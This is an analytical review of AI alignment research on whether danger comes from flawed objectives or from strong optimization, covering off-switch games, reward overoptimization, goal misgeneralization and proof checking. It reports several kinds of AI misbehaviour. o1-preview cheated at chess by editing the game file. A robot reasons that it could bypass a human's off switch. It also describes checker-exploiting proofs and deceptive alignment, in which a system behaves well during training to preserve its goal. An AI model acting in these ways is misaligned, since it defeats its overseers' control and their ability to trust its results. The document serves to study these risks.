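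One argument is that any attempt to specify a goal will be imperfect, because things people care about, such as happiness or being alive, are difficult to define in terms of basic physics. By instrumental convergence, an agent with such a goal would have reason to take apart its surroundings for resources, and people couldn't survive if this went far enough. Restrictions on the agent would fail because there are so many ways around them. For example, a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle might persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot, or damage its own cameras so that it can't see the circle.

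Kovarik and colleagues ask what a mathematical model would need to contain to test this argument. A model with a stationary Moon can't test the claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. Similarly, a model with two actions labeled "help" and "harm" can't test this argument. The model would need human concerns that aren't basic building blocks of its world, surroundings that the agent can dismantle, an outcome that represents extinction, and some way for the agent to get around restrictions.

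By this standard, the 2026 theorem can't show whether arbitrary goals are disastrous, because it assigns a true value directly to each outcome and doesn't model people or resources. It shows only how much information a safe objective would need if arbitrary goals are disastrous. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with all the necessary features would be too complex for rigorous proofs, and that experiments might require building the systems people are worried about. If they are right, the lack of a convincing proof of danger is weak evidence of safety.

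There could also be no real danger even if the hypothesis is true. It means that for almost every goal, there is some amount of optimization that would cause extinction. For a fairly good goal, that amount might be more than anyone could achieve. The case against building very capable agents depends on the stronger claim that an achievable amount of optimization would be deadly under the goals people are likely to give them.

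### Errors from training and evaluation

A system trained on a perfect objective might still fail to satisfy it, as the coin experiment described earlier showed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that a model of limited size may be unable to represent the ideal solution, that training data are always finite, and that training stops before it finds the best possible model. Since people can't state their goals exactly either, there will always be some gap between what they intend and what the system does.

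Maier and colleagues conclude that continued optimization is liable to end in loss of control. But errors in a proxy need not be large, and a proxy that is only ever slightly wrong does little damage however strong the search. They reply that nobody can measure how often very large errors occur, because that would require an exact statement of the true goal, and so they consider harmful over-optimization a plausible default. Not knowing how often large errors occur is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that they are common.

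In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) study evaluations that cover only some dimensions of quality. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all the dimensions, guided partly by the evaluation and partly by whatever concern for people's real goals it picked up in training. They prove that the agent neglects the dimensions the evaluation leaves out.

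Suppose that accuracy and readability matter equally, that the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and that evaluators reward only readability. If the agent weighs the evaluation and people's real goals equally, it spends 80% of its effort on readability, and total quality is about 5% below the best possible. If it gives the evaluation 90% of the weight, it spends 99% of its effort on readability, and the loss is about 23%. This is wasteful but not catastrophic, because quality in this model can't fall below zero, whereas hidden costs have no such limit.

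Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension of quality, ten tools have 55 dimensions and a hundred tools have 5,050. Evaluators who can check five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with ten tools and 10% with a hundred. Coverage keeps falling unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

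They argue that a single overall score could not solve this because one number provides only one dimension of feedback. This seems mistaken, since in their own model what people want is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the dimensions, and an agent trained on that number would divide its effort perfectly. The score would have to give each dimension the right weight, which is difficult but not by definition impossible.

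They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would spend part of its effort making its work harder to evaluate, so improvements in evaluation might not keep up with improvements in the agent. They have only a partial argument for this and keep it separate from their proofs.

### Goldilocks' law

If designers can't specify a good enough objective, they can still limit how hard an agent pursues a poor one. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". However little information a designer can provide, there is some proxy containing no more than that amount, and some level of optimization pressure, for which the agent does better on average than the best uninformed policy. The main condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out, so that the choice between them matters. The agent starts from an even mix of these policies,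 and a KL penalty keeps it close to that mix.

The proof uses a proxy made of a tiny multiple of true value plus random noise that follows a bell curve. A small enough amount of optimization pressure on this proxy increases true value, but the proof doesn't show by how much, or how much pressure is too much. In practice, nobody can build a proxy from true value. The noise in the proof also doesn't favor any particular kind of outcome, while the errors of a proxy that leaves out something important may well favor harmful ones. The theorem therefore shows that a helpful combination of proxy and pressure exists, but gives no method for finding one.

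Maier and colleagues face the same difficulty. They want a "principled limit" on optimization, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin. But they argue that nobody can tell in advance where optimization becomes harmful, so any margin is a guess. Developers could increase optimization gradually and watch for trouble, but this works only if mild failures come before severe ones.

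### Learning what people want along the way

Marklund and colleagues also want agents to keep learning people's preferences while they operate. The designer could correct an agent after seeing what it does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or find evidence of people's wishes in its surroundings. They leave open whether this would prevent catastrophe.

In their simple case, if the agent finds out which of the million worlds it is in before it asks for guidance, people need to tell it only about the outcomes possible in that world. With m at 0.01, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3 bits. This works only if the agent asks before doing anything irreversible and people can judge the outcomes it describes.

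Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and several colleagues have developed agents that treat their objective as uncertain. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues have the agent treat the stated objective as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer usually has particular situations in mind, so the stated objective is weak evidence of what they want in situations they never considered. The agent infers which true objectives would have led the designer to write the stated one, and avoids actions that might be bad under some of them. One way to do this, described in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), is to choose the plan with the best worst-case reward.

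Uncertainty about its objective doesn't by itself make an agent careful, because an agent that maximizes the average of the possible objectives and can't learn more about them behaves as if it were certain of that average. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how this changes when a person can provide information by switching a robot off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide.

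Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 points to her and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 points on average. If the robot waits, and she stops it only when the action is bad, the average is 8. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even though it expects the action to be good.

If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, waiting for the person to decide raises the average only from 9.7 to 9.9. If she also decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth only about 8.9, so by its own estimate the robot would do better to bypass her. Bypassing her may be right, as when a self-driving car ignores a toddler who presses the off switch, but it is dangerous if the robot's confidence is misplaced. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the person is imperfectly rational,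 the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be little use to anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes the person is the robot's only source of information. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

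### When a best guess is good enough

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) argues that an uncertain agent is sometimes right to pursue its most probable objective and ignore the rest. Suppose a robot has 100 hours to divide between two tasks. It thinks there is a 51% chance that people value only the first and a 49% chance that they value only the second. If every hour spent on the valued task is worth the same, the robot should spend all 100 on the first. Someone who values only the second would lose out, but might have agreed to this rule before learning which task the robot would consider more likely to be valued.

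According to Armstrong, people dislike this behavior because they know things about their values that the agent doesn't. For example, they know that returns diminish, so twice as much friendship wouldn't make up for a universe without fun. If the value of each task grows with the square root of the time spent on it, the robot should spend about 52 hours on the first and 48 on the second. The agent should also put the possible objectives on a common scale, so that it doesn't favor one just because it is easy to satisfy.

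The remaining condition is harder to meet. The agent must include the true objective among the possibilities it considers, and must not give it too low a probability. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise assumes that the agent starts with a probability for each possible true objective. If the true objective's probability starts at zero, no evidence will raise it. *When Goodharting is optimal* warns that an agent with a preference for simple objectives will tend to give the true one too low a probability, because human values are complicated.

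Yudkowsky replies to such proposals on Arbital that if people give the AI a bad formal definition of human values to learn about, evidence can't correct it, as in the heroin example above. The off-switch example has the same weakness, because the benefit of waiting shrinks as the robot grows more confident, whether or not it is learning about the right thing. A definition that the AI could never learn much about wouldn't help either, because nothing people did would count as evidence and the AI would have no reason to respond when they shouted "stop". Kovarik and colleagues add that an AI can optimize against the feedback process itself, since continual training on human feedback amounts to maximizing human approval over the long run.

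Uncertainty may therefore make specification easier, though it doesn't remove the problem. "Buy what's on the list on the fridge" is a short instruction, however long the list is. Similarly, a short, correct rule for where to find out what people want could give an AI far more information than the designer wrote down. The 2026 bound wouldn't apply, because it covers only objectives fixed before the agent learns about its environment. The designer would still have to get the rule right. In the heroin example, the rule directed the AI to the wrong source of information about what people want.

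## Whether an exact objective makes strong search safe

In a few fields, people can state exactly what they want, such as checkmate in chess or a valid proof in mathematics. Search has become very strong in these fields, so if strong search were dangerous whatever its objective, it should do harm there too.

### Games

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess engine, after about four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match between them, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It harmed nobody, and there is no reason to think that a thousand times more computing power would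 have made it dangerous.

The exact score only partly explains why a chess engine is safe, since the engine also considers only legal moves. Garrett Baker, a commenter under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, proposed two conditions for relying on such a system. Its environment must be small enough for people to state their goal accurately, and the system must be unable to infer that anything exists outside that environment. A chess engine meets both conditions, but a more general player wouldn't. Zvi Mowshowitz remarked in the same discussion that a person given the engine's task would buy a copy of Stockfish instead of learning chess.

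Some language models have taken a shortcut of this kind. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in about a third of its games without any hint that it could. When it succeeded, it did so by rewriting the file that stored the position so that the engine was losing. A player limited to legal moves can put a winning position in that file only by reaching one in the game, but a player that can edit the file can put one there directly, just as Bengio's grizzly could get the fish without doing the trick.

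An exact win condition also doesn't guarantee that a program will evaluate every position correctly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, although ordinary amateurs could beat their program. It often won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect. KataGo had trained on millions of games with the correct result, but its estimate of who was winning was still badly wrong in some rare positions. These errors led only to lost games, because KataGo can do nothing except place stones.

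### How a proof checker scores an attempt

Mathematics offers an exact score for much harder and more useful work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Most recent formal proofs use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The user states a theorem and writes a proof, which Lean translates into very small steps. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails, even if the proof is elegant, persuasive or nearly right.

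If the proof checker's kernel has no flaws and the formal statement is the intended one, an accepted theorem is true no matter how many attempts came before it. A stronger search is more likely to find a proof, but no more likely to get a false theorem accepted. Few real objectives have less proxy error than proof checking.

AI systems searched against this score at very large scale in 2026. In September, Anthropic released a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher did the work in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on his own version, noted in *FLT* (Xena, 2026) that this was the last theorem left to formalize on a well-known list of 100.

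In October 2026, Axiom Math finished formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The theorem's original proof took about a hundred mathematicians several decades. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, gives the formalization's length as 43.1 million lines. Axiom's announcement, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, reports that the work took 24 days. Axiom found a problem in one of the published arguments and had to use a different route.

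Both projects largely translated existing proofs. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread, had no proof to translate. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to a comparable setting for the full problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline runs from October 6 to November 16.

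The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, or more than 250,000 pages according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 of its files without an error, and he reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

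### Proving the wrong statement

A checker can confirm that a proof matches a statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Buzzard gives the example of someone writing Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false.

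People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a stray condition required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would cover no cases, and a one-line proof would pass. Reporting the mistake would not help a system whose objective is to find any proof that passes.

Gaps between a paper and its Lean code are fairly common. Buzzard estimates that of 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a narrower corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, so this isn't a system cheating. But a reader who sees only that a paper comes with checked code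 could easily overestimate how much of the paper was checked.

Long definitions make the comparison harder. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases that the theorem lists. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against most careless errors, since a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against an overly broad definition, such as one that counted any awkward group as a member of a known family.

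The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, and it was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, when *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it. After Alpöge's release, volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that he had proved exactly that statement. Neither he nor Claude could have changed the statement to make the proof easier.

### Exploiting the checker

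A flaw in the checker matters more when the theorem is harder. Suppose one attempt in a trillion is a real proof and one in a billion exploits a flaw. A search that continues until the checker accepts something will end with a bogus proof about 999 times in 1,000. If the theorem is false, every accepted proof will be bogus. In the original example, adding a second checker that misses only one in a million of the bogus proofs would make those that pass both checkers a thousand times rarer than real proofs, so only about one search in 1,000 would end with a bogus proof.

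This calculation assumes that the checkers' flaws are unrelated and that the search isn't aimed at them. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd, and nobody has found an exception. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because it failed to check one expression. A separate checker called nanoda did check that expression, but a week-old version accepted it because of an unrelated flaw. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report of nanoda's flaw.

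The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson still doubted the value of second checkers after this. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that got past the kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the kernel, and that the second checker nanoda caught all of them. A second checker is clearly worth having, but it offers less protection against a search that can look for weaknesses in both it and the kernel.

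Flaws can also lie outside the kernel's logic. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a very short bogus proof that Lean displayed as correct because of a bug in how it cuts up text. The bug affected Lean versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. This is a good reason to repeat such checks with programs written in other languages, as Sutherland and others did.

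Lean's developers responded to these discoveries with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Joachim Breitner, who supervised Claude's work on the checker, describes this work in *Riemann con leche* (2026). As de Moura notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain errors, so the developers also made a version in another language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. It is still possible that a flaw got past all the checkers, but very unlikely.

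These cases fit the proxy view well. Stronger search was harmful only where it found a way for something false to pass the check, and closing that gap solved the problem. The cases are not evidence that AI systems cheat on proofs without being asked. Breitner had yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to, and he dismissed the apparent exceptions as publicity stunts.

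### Isolated problems and isolated solvers

A proof checker examines only the finished file, which would be the same whether the system had used the computers assigned to it or stolen others. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls an extreme example from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI agent that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. The checker would accept a proof produced this way.

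On the proxy view, the danger here comes from an ordinary omission in the objective. People want a proof and also want to keep the solar system, but the score covers only the proof. The objective therefore measures mathematical correctness exactly but is a very poor measure of true value. Defenders of the strength view can reply that this makes the checker's exactness almost irrelevant. AI agents working on other tasks have sometimes taken actions that nobody intended, and no improvement to a checker would prevent that.

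In 2022, a commenter called DaemonicSigil guessed under Raemon's post that a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis. The 2026 proof fits that guess, since Claude did much of the work and no catastrophe followed. But this doesn't show that the outcome was safe because the problem was isolated from the real world. Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers questions about almost anything. Unlike a chess engine, it can certainly infer that a wider world exists. People also use it every day for work closely tied to that world, without catastrophe so far. The limits of its abilities, its training to behave well, or restrictions on what it could access might explain the safe outcome just as well.

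It also had expert help. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a known result about how many of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis requires. In the successful attempt, Alpöge chose the direction. The proof is therefore only limited evidence about what a system would do given a hard problem, a lot of computing power and no guidance.

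In the same 2022 discussion, Richard Ngo agreed that an arbitrarily powerful agent would be dangerous on almost any task, including chess, but he asked whether the first AI able to do a given task would have to be dangerous. He hoped that early systems would be much better at science than at taking over the world. For the Riemann hypothesis, at least, his hope seems to have been justified. But a proof about prime numbers doesn't test DaemonicSigil's concern, which was about tasks such as building a company in a competitive industry. DaemonicSigil expected trouble there because a system that can outwit competitors is close to realizing that it could outwit people in general.

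Yudkowsky found the proof alarming, even though he had once named a machine-checked proof of a very hard theorem as a plausible safe use of deep search. In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the same methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compared the announcement to a private company revealing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is not yet weapons-grade. Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

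If Yudkowsky is right, an isolated task gives less protection than it seems to. Exact scores make it possible to train a system very hard, and the abilities it gains may be useful far outside mathematics. The danger would depend on how the system uses those abilities, which its training score may not determine.

### When the right objective produces the wrong goal

The strongest objection to the proxy view concerns systems trained on a correct objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) point out that training such a system can involve two searches. The training process searches through the settings of a neural network and keeps those that score well. On varied tasks, the best settings may make the network itself perform a search, in which it compares possible actions by some internal standard.

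Training measures only behavior and never compares that internal standard with the objective, so any standard that leads to good behavior in training can survive. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, in which a system with a different goal understands that it is in training. It might behave well so that training would not change its goal, then pursue that goal once people relied on it. In that case, a perfect training score would not be evidence of what the system's goal was.

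In Yudkowsky's example of natural selection, the desire for sex was for a very long time a good enough substitute for the goal of leaving descendants. Contraception then let people satisfy the desire without having children. Their ancestors' behavior hadn't revealed the difference, because they had no way to separate sex from having children. The comparison is imperfect because evolution can't look ahead. Developers can test a system in new situations and train it further, but they still have to think of the situations that would reveal a difference.

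*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report by Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett, applies the argument to AI systems that could do years of original science. Such work must be specified by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps in advance. A system that can do it reliably must choose actions for their consequences and learn new facts and skills along the way. Gillen and Barnett argue that behavior in training leaves many aspects of such a system's goals undetermined, so unintended goals are the default. They think a good result is possible but unlikely with current methods.

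Their argument has the same weakness as the one that counts how many goals favor power. Many goals fit the training data, but they aren't necessarily equally likely, because training may favor some kinds over others. Carlsmith's suggestion that a slightly odd idea of honesty may be good enough also applies here. Their argument does show that people can't infer from good behavior alone that a system has the right goal.

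### Experiments with learned goals

The coin experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022). The agent ran past the coin, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding monsters with great skill. It had kept its abilities but was using them to reach the end of the level, which the researchers had never rewarded separately from the coin.

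If the coin is at the end of every training level, an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level get identical scores, so further training on those levels cannot separate them. If the coin is elsewhere in 2% of the levels, the agent that seeks the end can lose up to 2% of the available reward, so training can favor the agent that seeks the coin. Langosco and colleagues varied the share of levels with a randomly placed coin and found that the agent ran past the coin less often as the share grew.

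In another of their games, agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key helped the agents earn more rewards. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports the same problem in other kinds of system. One agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow an expert who knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following even as it lost points. The researchers also gave a large language model ten examples of asking for the values of two unknown numbers before adding them. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

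Later work suggests that a network can learn both the right goal and a wrong one, rather than only "the coin" or only "the end". In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network from the same line of experiments. It had been rewarded in training for reaching a piece of cheese near the top right corner of a maze. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. The researchers found eleven channels inside the network that tracked the position of the cheese, and by changing the values there they could partly control where the network went.

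Changing an agent's training objective can also help. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compared two objectives. The usual one is to maximize average reward. If the coin is away from the end in only one level in 10,000, an agent that always runs to the end still gets at least 99.99% of the maximum average reward, so training may well produce such an agent. The alternative is to minimize the agent's greatest regret, the largest amount by which it falls short of the best possible result in any level. The same agent does very badly on this measure because it misses the coin entirely in the rare levels. They prove that training can still produce the wrong goal when it comes close to the best average reward, but not when it comes close to the lowest possible greatest regret. In their experiments with small grid worlds,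 methods based on regret were more reliable, though they didn't always find the ideal agent.

These systems are all small or old, and most of their goals led to nothing worse than a low score. They show that the problem is real and that varied training can reduce it, but not how often a very capable system would learn a dangerous goal.

### A fault of strength or another proxy error

People who hold the proxy view can treat a learned goal as another proxy, with errors wherever it differs from what people want. Calling the training objective in the coin experiment exact is also misleading. The rule "reach the coin" was exact, but training used only its results on a particular set of levels, and those results fit two different rules equally well. The failure came from missing information and didn't require stronger optimization. In the regret experiments, optimizing the right quantity more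 thoroughly fixed the problem.

Defenders of the strength view can answer that nobody chose this proxy, and that rewriting the objective can't correct it because the objective was already right. Strength also affects how much harm a wrong goal can do. A weak training process might produce an agent that bumps into walls, while a strong one produces an agent that runs skillfully to the wrong place. On harder tasks, strong training may favor systems that plan, and a system that plans well for the wrong goal is much more dangerous than one with a few bad habits. If some systems behave well only to protect their goals, more training on the same tests might make them better at passing those tests without making them safer.

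The proxy view explains the cause better. A dangerous planner differs from an equally able, helpful one because its goal is wrong, and the strength of training doesn't by itself determine which of the two results. But this argument requires "objective" to mean the goal a finished system acts on as well as the one people wrote down, and nobody yet knows how to reliably identify a large model's goal.

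A lot depends on whether people apply the exact score only in training or also to what the system produces later. AlphaZero and the agent in the coin experiment used it only in training, and nothing checked what they did afterward. A proof checker can examine every proof a system produces, even after training. A prover that had learned some other goal might refuse to work or misuse the computers it ran on, but it couldn't get a false theorem past a sound checker.

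## What training experiments and deployed systems show

Most useful work has no exact score, so developers train AI systems on approximate ones. If researchers keep the score fixed and search harder, either view could explain a bad result. They learn more by changing the score while keeping the strength of the search about the same. If the proxy view is right, the result should then depend heavily on the score's errors, which the strength view gives no reason to expect.

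### Searching harder against one reward model

Language model developers often train on human judgments. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the language model toward answers that score well. Finding out when this training goes too far would require people to judge the answers at every stage, which is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true reward.

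The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

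With both methods, true reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, calculated with natural logarithms. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

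If α is 1 and β is 0.2, true reward is highest when the system picks from about 1,400 answers, and the whole gain is lost when it picks from about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

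One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest proxy score out of ten was "A sponge", but the highest-scoring answer out of a hundred was about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Both views predict a fall like this. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to extremal failure, in which a proxy stops tracking the goal in unusual cases, because simple random noise would have slowed the rise in true reward without reversing it. Two of their other results fit poorly with the strength view. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n sampling did before it produced the same gain or the same damage, so distance alone doesn't determine the harm. And a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true reward at almost the same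 KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, although one might have expected a more capable model to exploit the proxy sooner.

That comparison covers only two models, both tiny by current standards. Neither could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and the paper warns that its curves may not apply to models that can.

### How often true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how common such falls are in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees. They gave each environment a random true reward and a series of proxies, some very close to the true reward and others almost unrelated to it. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. This figure depends on the mix of environments and proxies they chose, so it is a poor guide to how often real proxies fail, but it shows that strong optimization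 of a wrong objective often doesn't cause such a fall. Defenders of the strength view could fairly reply that a small grid contains nothing dangerous for an optimizer to find.

The paper's explanation is geometric. A person wants to get as far north as possible in a fenced field, but their compass is off by 45 degrees and points northeast. Crossing the open field takes them north as well as east. When they reach the fence, they follow it in whichever direction still makes progress by the compass. If the fence runs east and slightly south, they move south with every step. The field stands for everything the agent could do, and the compass for the proxy. Stronger optimization brings the agent to more fences, and at each one it may turn the wrong way, which it would never do with an accurate compass.

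It follows that if the compass is off by at most an angle θ, the walker should stop once each step makes less than sin θ times as much progress by the compass as a step in the open field. If θ is 45 degrees, this threshold is 71%. Progress drops to 42% along a fence that runs 20 degrees south of east, so the walker should stop at the fence. If θ were 10 degrees, the threshold would be only 17%, and the walker could go further.

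In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this reward because it guards against the worst case. For example, if the walker had wanted to go east, following the fence would have been right. Developers would also need to know the largest possible error in their proxy. If they set θ too low, the agent can do as much damage as it would without the rule.

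### Better reward models

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the proxy reward model while keeping the language model the same. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and the trend was smooth enough to predict the peak true reward. For best-of-n sampling, halving β doubles the peak true reward and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. In the example above, this would raise the best number of answers to choose from from about 1,400 to about 200 billion. But the curve still has a peak unless β is zero, so larger reward models did not remove it.

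More data also helped once the proxies had about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the results substantially. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, so what the proxies lacked was information about how the gold model scored responses.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

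They also proved, for a simplified model, that the gain in true reward over the original language model is at most about

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM)).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimization can't raise the limit, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are better.

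Each doubling of the data therefore supports about one more bit of optimization. Going from 10 bits to 30 would take about a million times as many comparisons. Doubling the possible gain could require increasing the number of relevant comparisons from 1,000 to a trillion.

These figures shouldn't be taken too literally. Like the theorem about specifying a safe objective, the proof treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so it leaves out most of what a reward model can learn by generalizing. The experiments reach only 13 bits, and for the smallest proxy, a curve that grows with the logarithm itself fitted about as well. Still, the results go in the direction the proxy view predicts, since a more accurate proxy makes stronger optimization useful. They also give some support to caution about strength, because the limit rises slowly.

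### Verifiers with known faults

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that marks each answer right or wrong, for example by comparing it with a key or running tests on code. Researchers can add known kinds of faults to an accurate verifier, which changes little besides the proxy.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied random mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns 0.8 points on average and a wrong one earns 0.3. Training compares answers to the same question with one another, so it responds to the difference, J, which here is 0.5. In the paper's idealized model, the share p of answers that are wrong changes at the rate

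−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

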